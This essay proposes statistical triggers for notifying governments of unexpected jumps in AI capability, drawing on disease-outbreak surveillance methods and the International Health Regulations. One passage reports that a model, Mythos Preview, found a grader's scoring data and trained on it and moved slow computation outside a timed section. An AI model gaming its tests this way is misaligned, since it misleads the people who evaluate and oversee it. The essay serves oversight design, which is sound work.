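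Epoch AI's prediction interval for November 2026 has the same one-in-20 chance of a result above its top edge, but that edge is five months ahead. Epoch AI's resampling also accounts for uncertainty in the scores, which the textbook formula does not treat separately.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the new model's score is as precise as the earlier ones, but at the frontier it is usually less precise. METR says the confidence intervals around its time horizons often extend by a factor of two in both directions. If horizons double every four months, a factor of two corresponds to four months of progress, so the standard deviation is about two months. Allowing for errors in human completion times widened the intervals by 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which would raise the standard deviation to about 2.3 months.

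The uncertainty is greater for the strongest models. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.5 times the estimate, a gap of ten months of progress at the same doubling time. In one test, METR added about as much random noise to the human task times as it thinks they already contain. This raised the model's estimated horizon by between 0% and 150%, and a 150% increase is more than five months of progress.

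The change of task suite in January 2026 provides another check, since it moved the horizons of four models that METR (2026) singled out. At a four-month doubling time, the changes were equivalent to −2.5, −4.9, +2.5 and +0.6 months, with a root mean square of about three months. These four are probably among the larger changes, so three months is likely too high for a typical model.

The choice of curve adds an error that the formula leaves out, because the formula assumes a straight line. On the index, that choice alone moved one hypothetical model's lead by more than five months. Comparing several curves does not cover every possibility either. Epoch AI did not let its quadratic and log-augmented curves bend downwards, so if progress slowed, those baselines would be too high and a trigger based on them would miss jumps. Epoch AI also gave every score equal weight, so a very uncertain score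 affects the line as much as a precise one.

The formula also treats each release as an independent draw, but models released close together often share methods, and versions of one model share most of their errors. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. If 20 independent models a year each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, 36% of years have none. If the 20 come in five groups of four near-identical models, 77% of years have none, but false alarms come four at a time, which looks like strong confirmation.

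Saturated tests cause errors in only one direction, by hiding real jumps. At a four-month doubling time, a threshold seven months ahead of trend is about 3.4 times the expected horizon. METR's older suite had a 16-hour limit, so METR could check such a threshold only while the expected horizon was below about 4.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached that level by November 2025. After that, METR could not have reliably told with that suite whether a model exceeded the threshold, however wide the error bars.

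### A worked example

Suppose time horizons double every four months, developers release 20 frontier models a year, and the total error in a model's measured lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. Published figures make these assumptions plausible.

If the total standard deviation is three months and measurement error has a standard deviation of two, ordinary scatter and the choice of curve have to account for about 2.2 months, because the squares of independent errors add (9 − 4 = 5, and √5 ≈ 2.2). The residuals on the index are smaller, at about one month. Epoch AI's prediction interval implies a larger standard deviation of about three months, since its top edge is five months ahead. Its bottom edge is only three months behind, so the real errors are lopsided and the normal distribution is an approximation.

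The number of releases depends on which models count as frontier. METR's March analysis covers 20 models from three years, or about seven a year. Epoch AI's index had 149 models from four years, or about 37 a year, and many of those were well behind the leaders.

The trigger is only for models ahead of trend, so its error bar is one-sided. An ordinary model has a 5% chance of landing more than 1.645 standard deviations above the line, which is 4.9 months here. With 20 releases a year, a trigger at that threshold produces an average of one false alarm a year. The 1% threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the line, or 7.0 months, and produces an average of one false alarm every five years.

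Suppose an advance adds a fixed number of months to a model's score. The table shows how often the model would then exceed each threshold.

| Size of the jump | Clears the 5% bar (4.9 months) | Clears the 1% bar (7.0 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 9% |
| 6 months | 64% | 37% |
| 9 months | 91% | 75% |
| 12 months | 99% | 95% |

A government using the higher bar would miss nearly two-thirds of six-month jumps. Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index in April 2026 would have been right at the 1% bar.

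Better measurement helps much more than moving the bar. If the total error fell from three months to 1.5, the bar for a 1% false-alarm rate would drop to 3.5 months, and 95% of six-month jumps would exceed it. Adding longer tasks and more human timings therefore reduces both false alarms and missed jumps.

### How a real alarm system performed

Public health agencies have run alarms like this for decades, with far more data than AI forecasters have. For more than 20 years, the agency that collected laboratory reports for England and Wales used the Farrington method, which compares the number of cases of each disease each week with the number expected from past years.

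Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, a study that Farrington co-authored, set out how it works. The regression fits a trend to the logarithm of the expected count, μ:

log(μ) = θ + β × week

The fit uses only the seven weeks around the same date in each of the previous five years, which allows for seasons. The method gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, because they may have been outbreaks. It also assumes that the variance of the counts is φ × μ, where φ is at least 1 and measures how much more the counts scatter than pure chance would produce. The upper bound is

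U = μ × (1 + (2/3) × z × √(φμ + V) ÷ μ)^(3/2)

V is the variance of the estimate of μ, and z sets the false-alarm rate, as 1.645 and 2.326 did above. Like a prediction interval, the square root includes both the scatter of single observations and the uncertainty about the line. The powers correct for the lopsided distribution of counts.

For example, suppose the expected count is 20, φ is 1.5, V is 4, and z is 2.58, which is meant to give one false alarm in 200 weeks. U is then 36.8, so the method flags a week with 37 cases. It also calculates an exceedance score, (count − μ) ÷ (U − μ), and flags scores of 1 or more. A week with 30 cases scores 0.6. Epidemiologists receive the flagged diseases in order of their scores and decide what to investigate.

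To test the method, Enki and colleagues needed data with known outbreaks. They took real weekly counts from 1991 to 2011, separated each disease's outbreaks from its baseline, moved the outbreaks one year later, and added them back to the baseline. Across 959 diseases, the original method raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. Two newer versions raised about half as many false alarms, at 0.76% and 0.87%, and detected 51–53% of outbreaks. All three detected about half of the outbreaks lasting one week and more than 80% of those lasting at least seven weeks.

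With 959 diseases, a rate of 1.63% produces about 16 false flags a week. The newer versions cut this to about eight, and Public Health England, the agency responsible by then, adopted one of them even though it missed a few more outbreaks.

The method's usual setting is meant to give false alarms in 0.5% of weeks, so the real rate was higher than intended for every version. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, also found rates above the target in simulated data. With a target of 0.5%, the original method gave 2.3% false alarms and detected 56.9% of outbreaks, while an improved version gave 1.0% and detected 43.3%. None of the 21 methods they compared avoided the trade-off between detecting more outbreaks and raising fewer false alarms. For example, one method detected 83% of outbreaks but raised false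 alarms in 11% of weeks.

If AI triggers exceeded their intended false-alarm rates by the same factor of two to five, a threshold designed for one false alarm every five years would produce one every one to two and a half years. They could easily do worse, because the trend for reasoning models has only 13 record-setting models, while the Farrington method has five years of weekly counts for each disease.

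### Several measures at once

Governments will want to watch several abilities, such as hacking, software engineering and biology, and each measure brings its own false alarms. Five independent measures at the 1% bar give 5 × 20 × 1% = 1 false alarm a year, as many as a single measure at the 5% bar.

*An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* describes the same problem in disease surveillance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the measures, but according to the paper this can be extremely conservative. In the worked example, each of the five measures would get a rate of 0.2% instead of 1%, and its bar would rise from 7.0 to 8.6 months. A six-month jump on one measure would then clear the bar only 19% of the time, compared with 37% at the 1% bar. If the jump appeared on all five measures, at least one would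 clear the higher bar 65% of the time.

Averaging the five leads works even better for general jumps. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 1.3 months and a 1% bar of 3.1 months. About 98% of six-month jumps on all five measures would clear that bar. But a six-month jump on one measure raises the average by just 1.2 months, so it would clear the bar only 8% of the time. The average therefore works well for tracking general capability, but a skill that is dangerous by itself, such as hacking, needs its own bar.

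In practice, the measures are partly correlated, so five of them would produce between one false alarm every five years and one a year. They still disagree often enough to matter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

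### When the trend gets steeper

A bar set for single models is slow to detect a lasting acceleration. If the pace of progress doubles, the frontier moves another month ahead of the old trend line each month, so the typical new model crosses the 1% bar only after seven months. If the pace rises by half, this takes 14 months.

With a release every 0.6 months, there is a better than even chance that at least one model crosses early by luck within five months of the change, but one crossing cannot show that the trend is steeper. The many models that are two to five months ahead provide good evidence together, which is lost if a rule judges each model separately.

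A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds this evidence up. After each release, the forecaster updates a running total, using the formula in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*:

new total = max(0, old total + lead ÷ standard deviation − k)

The trigger fires when the total exceeds a limit, h. The allowance k stops small leads from adding up, and the total never goes below zero, so a run of weak models cannot hide a later acceleration. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift to be detected, measured in standard deviations. The common default of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, which is three months here. By a standard approximation, an h of about 2.84 then gives one false alarm per 100 ordinary releases, or one in five years, the same rate as the 1% bar.

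The table follows the total after progress doubles its pace, assuming that every model lands exactly on the new trend.

| Release | Months since the change | Lead over old line, in standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
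| 8 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The running total passes 2.84 at the eighth release, while the first of these models to cross the 1% bar would be the twelfth. The running total is also faster by a similar margin when the gain is a lasting step. If every model from some date on is three months ahead, it takes about six releases on average to raise an alarm, compared with 11 for the single bar.

The running total is bad at detecting a single large jump. If the total starts at zero, a model seven months ahead adds only 1.8 to it, and even one ten months ahead leaves it just below the limit. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* reports a hospital trial in which a CUSUM method detected five of seven sudden outbreaks, while the other five methods detected all seven. CUSUM rules can also raise many false alarms if they aren't tuned to the data. With default settings, the four variants that Bédubourg and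 Le Strat tested detected 77–84% of outbreaks but raised alarms in 40–44% of weeks without one.

Running totals and single bars therefore work best together. If each gives one false alarm in five years, using both gives at most two. A running total also needs a score for every release, and METR may measure a model late or skip it.

A simpler option is to require two releases in a row above a lower bar. If ordinary models cross that bar 10% of the time, two independent ones in a row will do so 1% of the time. The bar can then drop from 7.0 months to 3.8. If the pace doubled, the seventh and eighth releases would cross it, so this rule would raise the alarm at the same time as the running total. Factories also use a rule with no bar, which raises an alarm after nine results in a row on the same side of the line. Ordinary models would land above the line nine times in a row about once in 1,000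 releases.

Repeat rules are easy to write into an agreement and to check by hand. But two versions of the same model are not independent evidence, so a rule should require the two models to come from different developers. A one-off jump by a single developer would never trigger such a rule.

### Frozen and rolling baselines

All of these calculations compare new models with a line fitted to earlier ones. If forecasters refit the line after each release, any unexpected gain shifts the line's predictions for later models.

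Some of this happens immediately if the fit includes the model under examination. Refitting a straight line with the new model included divides that model's gap by the bracket in the prediction-interval formula. In the index example the bracket was 1.51, so a model six months ahead of the old line would be only four months ahead of the refitted line. It would have cleared the 5% bar before the refit and missed it afterwards. The fit should therefore always leave out the model under examination.

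Later refits absorb the rest. Forecasters fit a frozen baseline once and then extend it, while they refit a rolling baseline to a recent window of data. The table shows how far the typical model is above each baseline after the pace of progress doubles, measured in months of progress at the old pace. It assumes evenly spaced releases with no scatter.

| Months since the change | Frozen line | 24-month rolling window | 12-month rolling window |
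|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 24 | 24.0 | 0 | 0 |

If progress permanently doubles its pace, the typical model rises above a rolling trend line by at most 4/27 of the length of the line's window. The window would have to be almost four years long for that gap to reach the 1% bar, but reasoning models have existed for little more than two years. With a shorter window, only models that land above the new trend by chance would cross the bar.

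A trend line fitted to a 12-month window also fully absorbs a one-off jump of six months of progress after four months. For the next eight months, the line is too high by up to two months of progress, so a second jump has to be that much larger to count.

Refitting the trend line also changes how many months ahead of trend a given score is. ryan_greenblatt puts the doubling time of METR's horizons at 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. A model with twice the expected horizon would therefore be 210 days ahead of trend by the older figure and 135 days ahead by the newer one, and only the older figure would put it past the 5% bar.

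Epidemiologists face the same problem. Zareie and colleagues explain that leaving past outbreaks in the baseline raises the threshold and makes the alarm less sensitive. The Farrington method's weighting greatly reduces this effect, but some remains, and more remains when there were more outbreaks. Researchers sometimes freeze the baseline instead. *Changes in Health Care Access during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Japan, used the Farrington method with a baseline that ended in December 2019, because Japan identified its first COVID-19 case the next month. Otherwise, the pandemic would gradually have become part of the baseline.

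A frozen baseline has its own drawbacks. Uncertainty about the slope matters more the further the line is extended, so the error bar has to widen. In the index example, the prediction interval is nearly 1.5 times as wide two years after the last model as after five months. A frozen line also keeps setting off the trigger after a lasting acceleration. A year after the pace doubles, about 95% of new models would cross the 1% bar.

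A frozen trend line is still the better choice for a notification trigger, provided that the rule sets the date of the next refit in advance. A rolling line can hide an acceleration completely, while the main drawback of a frozen line is repeated notifications of a change that governments already know about.

### What a notification costs

The right false-alarm rate for a trigger depends on how burdensome a notification is and how much harm it could prevent. There is no purely statistical reason to choose 5% or 1%.

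Let P be the probability that a jump is real, C the cost of notifying, and L the loss that a notification would avert if the jump is real. A government that notifies pays C either way. If it stays silent, it expects to lose P × L. Notifying is therefore worthwhile when C is less than P × L, or

P > C ÷ L

L is the loss that the warning could avert, which may be much smaller than the total harm. L is close to zero if the warning leaves nobody time to act, so speed can matter as much as accuracy. Burkom (2003), writing about detecting biological attacks, cites cost-benefit studies that found potentially large savings from starting the public health response even a couple of days earlier.

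To use the rule, a government has to turn a lead in months into P. Comparing the lead with a 1% bar isn't enough, because the bar is based on how rarely an ordinary model gets that far and doesn't account for how common jumps are. Enki and colleagues calculate the equivalent probability for diseases with Bayes' theorem, which combines the probability of the observed count during an outbreak, its probability without one, and the share of weeks that have outbreaks. The same method works for models. Suppose one release in 20 is a real jump and every jump is worth six months. With an error of three months, a lead of x months multiplies the odds of a jump, which start at 1 to 19, by e^(2x/3 − 2).

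A three-month lead leaves the probability that a model is a jump at 5%. A seven-month lead, which is the 1% bar, raises it to 43%, so a model at that bar is still slightly more likely to be ordinary.

Setting P equal to C ÷ L and solving for x gives the best bar for each cost.

| Cost of notifying ÷ loss averted | Best bar, months ahead | False alarms | Six-month jumps above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
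| 1% | 0.5 | 8 a year | 97% |
| 10% | 4.1 | 1.6 a year | 73% |
| 25% | 5.8 | 1 in 2 years | 53% |
| 50% | 7.4 | 1 in 8 years | 32% |

A notification that imposes little burden, such as a confidential message to another country's AI agency, should have a threshold barely above the trend line. If the burden falls to 0.1% of the averted loss, the best threshold is three months below the line, and it is simpler to send a message about every frontier release. Notifications that impose a large burden, such as a public alert or a request to delay a release, need a threshold so high that most six-month jumps fall below it. It makes sense to send a low-burden notification first, then run further tests to reduce the error in the estimated lead over the trend before deciding on a high-burden one.

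C includes the time of the people who receive the notification. Burkom requires that the number of alerts stay manageable for the officials who investigate them. Eight false alarms a year are probably manageable for a government agency, but five independent measures with that same rate would produce 40, and officials might stop reading them carefully.

A developer that has to notify may also reveal commercial secrets or delay a product, while most of the loss that notifying averts would have fallen on other people. If developers chose their own threshold, they would set it higher than is good for everyone else.

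The weakest input is the share of releases that are real jumps, because too few have occurred to estimate it well. If the share is one in 100 instead of one in 20, every bar in the table rises by 2.5 months, more than the difference between the 5% bar and the 1% bar.

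## How would a notification rule use a trend line?

The International Health Regulations already require governments to report unexpected events. Countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of health emergencies that could cross borders. The old version covered three diseases, so an official only had to recognise one of them. The 2005 version, in force since 2007, covers emergencies of any kind, including ones nobody has seen before, so its drafters had to explain how an official should recognise those. Anyone writing a rule about unexpected AI capabilities would also have to explain how to recognise them.

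### Four questions about an outbreak

The drafters' solution is in Annex 2 of the regulations, which *Global Public Health Security* summarises. A national official answers four questions about an event:

- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is it reasonably likely to spread to other countries?
- Is it reasonably likely to make other countries restrict trade or travel?

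If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Countries have 48 hours to make that assessment, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023). A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild poliovirus or a new subtype of human influenza, regardless of the answers.

Annex 2 gives examples of "unusual or unexpected" events but no numbers. An event qualifies if its cause is unknown, if cases are more severe than expected, if it is unusual for the area, season or population, or if the country had already eliminated the disease. To apply any of these examples, the official has to know what is normal.

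*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested how well the questions work. An investigator applied them to 175 past disease events, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was unusual 58.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for international spread and 96% for trade and travel restrictions. Some of the disagreement must come from the experts' hindsight. Edelstein and colleagues mainly attribute the disagreement over unusualness to how broad that criterion is, and suggest making it more specific if over-reporting ever becomes a problem.

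Countries seem to apply Annex 2 consistently. An earlier study found high agreement among national officials on which events to notify, but it covered too few events to show whether the officials were right. Agreement wouldn't show that a trend baseline was right either, because everyone who runs the same fit gets the same answer.

Vague wording can cover a threat that nobody foresaw, while a trend line covers only abilities that somebody already measures. An AI rule could therefore keep the structure of Annex 2 and set a numerical threshold only for the question of whether an event is unexpected.

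### A company threshold based on the rate of progress

At least one AI developer already has a rule that depends on a trend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. To meet it, Anthropic must either have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

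The baseline for judging whether progress has doubled is the higher of two rates, the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI and the rate it would expect without that help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean 81-fold growth in a year, because two ordinary years give 9 × 9.

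An earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar, so Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April. Such details also matter outside the company, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

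According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a steady trend line is enough to rule out that the threshold has been crossed, because AI cannot have accelerated overall progress if that progress has not accelerated. A steeper line only leads to further investigation, because extra staff or compute could also have caused it.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

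On 10 November Anthropic amended its stock market filing to say it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, and the filing gave no details of the expected models.

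Both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about a forecast. But a government relying on this threshold would have had trouble knowing when to act. Nobody could tell 1.97 from 2 with the data available, and the decision depended on a judgement about causes and a forecast that outsiders could not check. An international rule could let a large lead over the trend trigger the early steps by itself, and officials would look into its cause afterwards.

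### Choices to make before the first model arrives

Since averages hide a jump in one skill, a rule needs a separate measure for each ability that governments worry about, such as hacking. It also needs a provision for tests that become too easy. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that its automated research tasks no longer provide evidence that a model falls short of its thresholds. AISI's hacking exercises reached the same point that month. If a perfect score counted as "no measurable jump", the trigger would stop working for the strongest models. A safer default is to treat any perfect score as requiring consultation with other governments until a harder test exists.

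Test scores also need human review. On one of Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview found the data the grader used for scoring and trained on it. On another, it moved the slow part of a computation outside the timed section. Anthropic excluded these runs, but a rule should not rely on every developer doing so.

Developers have the best data but are poor candidates to fit the line because they have a stake in the result. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers are a good starting point for choosing who fits the line. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and their revenue should not depend on working with AI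 developers. States might still suspect a rival's institute of tuning the line, so several institutes could run the same published code on the same stored file of scores.

The baseline has to stay fixed between scheduled revisions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes. A company can reasonably revise a voluntary policy as it learns, but in an agreement between states, each revision would invite the suspicion that somebody had moved the line to suit a particular model. Refitting the line only once a year, on a date written into the rule, largely avoids this. For a few months after each refit, the institutes could report leads over both the old and new lines to show how much of a change came from the refit.

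A rule that covers only public releases would apply too late. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Its policy does cover internal models, but allows 30 days to publish an analysis after the company determines that one poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. The notification period in an international rule should start at a model's first widespread internal use. The baseline would then have to use the dates of first widespread internal use for earlier models too. Comparing an internal date with a line fitted to release dates would make a model with Mythos Preview's schedule appear 1.4 months further ahead of the trend.

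Developers also save many checkpoints during training. For its biological tests, Anthropic reports the highest score across several of them. This is a sensible way to find the upper limit of an ability, but it biases a comparison with a trend. If three checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors of two months, the best score would be about 1.7 months too high on average. A developer could still use such scores to pick its strongest checkpoint if it then compared only later tests of that checkpoint with the trend.

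A notification rule can restrict who sees the results, as health reporting does. By December 2011, WHO's secure website carried 24 events reported by the United States (*Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*). For AI, the testing institute needs the raw results, but other governments need only the name of the test, the lead in months and its error bars, none of which reveals how a developer trained the model. Anthropic's policy similarly gives outside reviewers its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions and gives the public a shorter version.

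### Repeating the test, consulting, notifying

A rule could include a step between silence and formal notification. Anthropic's policy notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter consequences. British health officials already have such a step. When they strongly suspect a case of a reportable disease but lack laboratory confirmation, they may discuss it with WHO, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

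The previous section assumed a total error of three months in a model's measured lead, which combined a two-month measurement error with error from ordinary scatter and the choice of curve. Repeating the test on new tasks reduces only the measurement error. The total falls to 2.6 months with two tests and 2.5 with three. The table uses these figures and assumes 20 frontier releases a year.

| Step | Condition | Who learns of it | Ordinary models that get this far |
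|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | One test shows a lead above 3 months | The developer and its national AI institute | About 3 a year |
| Consult | Two tests average above 4.4 months | A few partner institutes, in confidence | At most 1 a year |
| Notify | Three tests average above 5.9 months | Every government in the agreement | At most 1 in 5 years |

The second and third bars are the 5% and 1% bars for the smaller errors. Each test has to use different tasks, because a model mostly passes or fails the same tasks every time.

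Suppose a developer puts a new model into widespread internal use on 1 March. Time horizons on the agreed hacking test double every four months, and the frozen baseline for that date is 10 hours. Two weeks later the national institute measures a horizon of 30 hours. That is three times the baseline, which puts the model 1.58 doublings, or 6.3 months, ahead of the trend, so the institute repeats the test.

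The second set of tasks gives 22 hours, a lead of 4.6 months. The average is now 5.4 months, which is high enough for consulting but would be too low to notify even with a third test. The institute informs its partners in confidence. They can check whether other developers' models show the same gain, and ask the developer whether it used far more compute than usual or a new training method. One partner runs the third test on its own private tasks.

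The third test gives 36 hours, or 7.4 months ahead of the trend. The average of the three is 6.1 months, so the government notifies every other party. If the third result had been 14 hours, the average would have been 4.3 months and the government would not have notified anyone. WHO's flowchart for Annex 2 has an instruction for events that don't meet its criteria: "Reassess when more information becomes available." A stronger checkpoint or a harder test would be a good reason to reassess in this case.

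Under these assumptions, the three steps lead to notification for about half of all six-month jumps without more false alarms, compared with 37% for a single test at the 1% bar. About 70% of the jumps would at least reach consultation. Further testing would not help much. Even unlimited tests would leave the final bar at 5.2 months, because ordinary models would still scatter around the line.

The procedure is slow, however. With three tests of two weeks each, notification comes six weeks after first internal use. For Mythos Preview, that would have been the day of its public announcement, and consultation would have started two weeks earlier. Institutes could save time by running all three tests at once for any model that is far ahead of the trend on its developer's own scores.

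Drafters should test such a rule on past models before adopting it. According to PAHO, WHO added case scenarios to its guidance on Annex 2 after consulting experts and users in 2008. Scenarios for AI could be based on real releases, such as GPT-4, the first reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.6 and both versions of Mythos Preview. The steps judge each model separately, so a rule would still need a running total across releases to detect a lasting acceleration.

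### Objections

Wiblin points out that an expected gain can be dangerous, which is a serious problem for a trend-based rule. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 on this task as notable, so Mythos Preview passed that threshold with a gain too small to set off any trend-based trigger. The health regulations deal with this problem by listing diseases that countries must always report. An AI rule could similarly list specific abilities and require notification for any model that has one, regardless of its lead over the trend line. The trend line would then be used only to show when preparations will be late.

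Developers might also try to keep a model's lead small. If the lead were measured at public release, holding the model in the example back for another six weeks would cut its lead from 6.1 months to 4.7 and avoid the notification. Measuring the lead when internal use begins would remove that option, but only if developers report internal use honestly, so someone would have to check their records. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and a rule could require a similar review.

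A developer will find it harder to choose favourable tests if the rule names the tests in advance and institutes keep some of the tasks private. Weak testing is a more common problem and can happen without bad faith. Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens at a time during its research tasks, although some could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and reported the new scores, which did not change its earlier conclusions. An institute that tests the model itself might make similar mistakes, but it has no reason to leave them uncorrected.

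A state may not want to reveal that it is ahead, and health officials have faced similar pressure. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share is probably higher, since people rarely volunteer this. Under the regulations, WHO may also use reports from sources other than the country concerned, and countries must, as far as practicable, inform WHO of risks they identify outside their own territory (*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*).

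Other governments could do the same for AI models that they can use, by running the agreed test themselves and raising the result in consultation. This wouldn't work for a model that a state keeps inside a military or intelligence programme. Reporting a confidential figure in months would reveal little about the state's methods, but it would reveal its lead, which the state may want to hide. A state would report the figure only if it valued its rivals' notifications more than its own secrecy, which is more plausible for commercial models than for secret ones. The rule would therefore work best for models that many people will soon be able to use anyway.

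Most dangerous abilities also lack a long series of past scores, and with few models the prediction interval is too wide to use. If releases are evenly spaced, the 1% bar for the next model is about 58 times the usual scatter when the line is fitted to only three earlier models, about five times with six models, and about three times with 13. An institute can build the series faster by running older models on a new test, unless they all score near zero. Opus 4.6 exploited the flaws that Anthropic had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, so there was almost no trend to extend when Mythos Preview did far better.

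Human performance can serve as the baseline until enough models have been tested to fit a trend line. On a biological sequence design task, Anthropic compared its models with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, whom Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. Mythos Preview's average score was above the group's 75th percentile on both parts of the task, but it did not beat the best person on either. This kind of comparison can't show how many months ahead of trend a model is. A rule could still require consultation the first time a model passes a fixed percentile of human scores, then switch to a trend line once about six models have taken the test.
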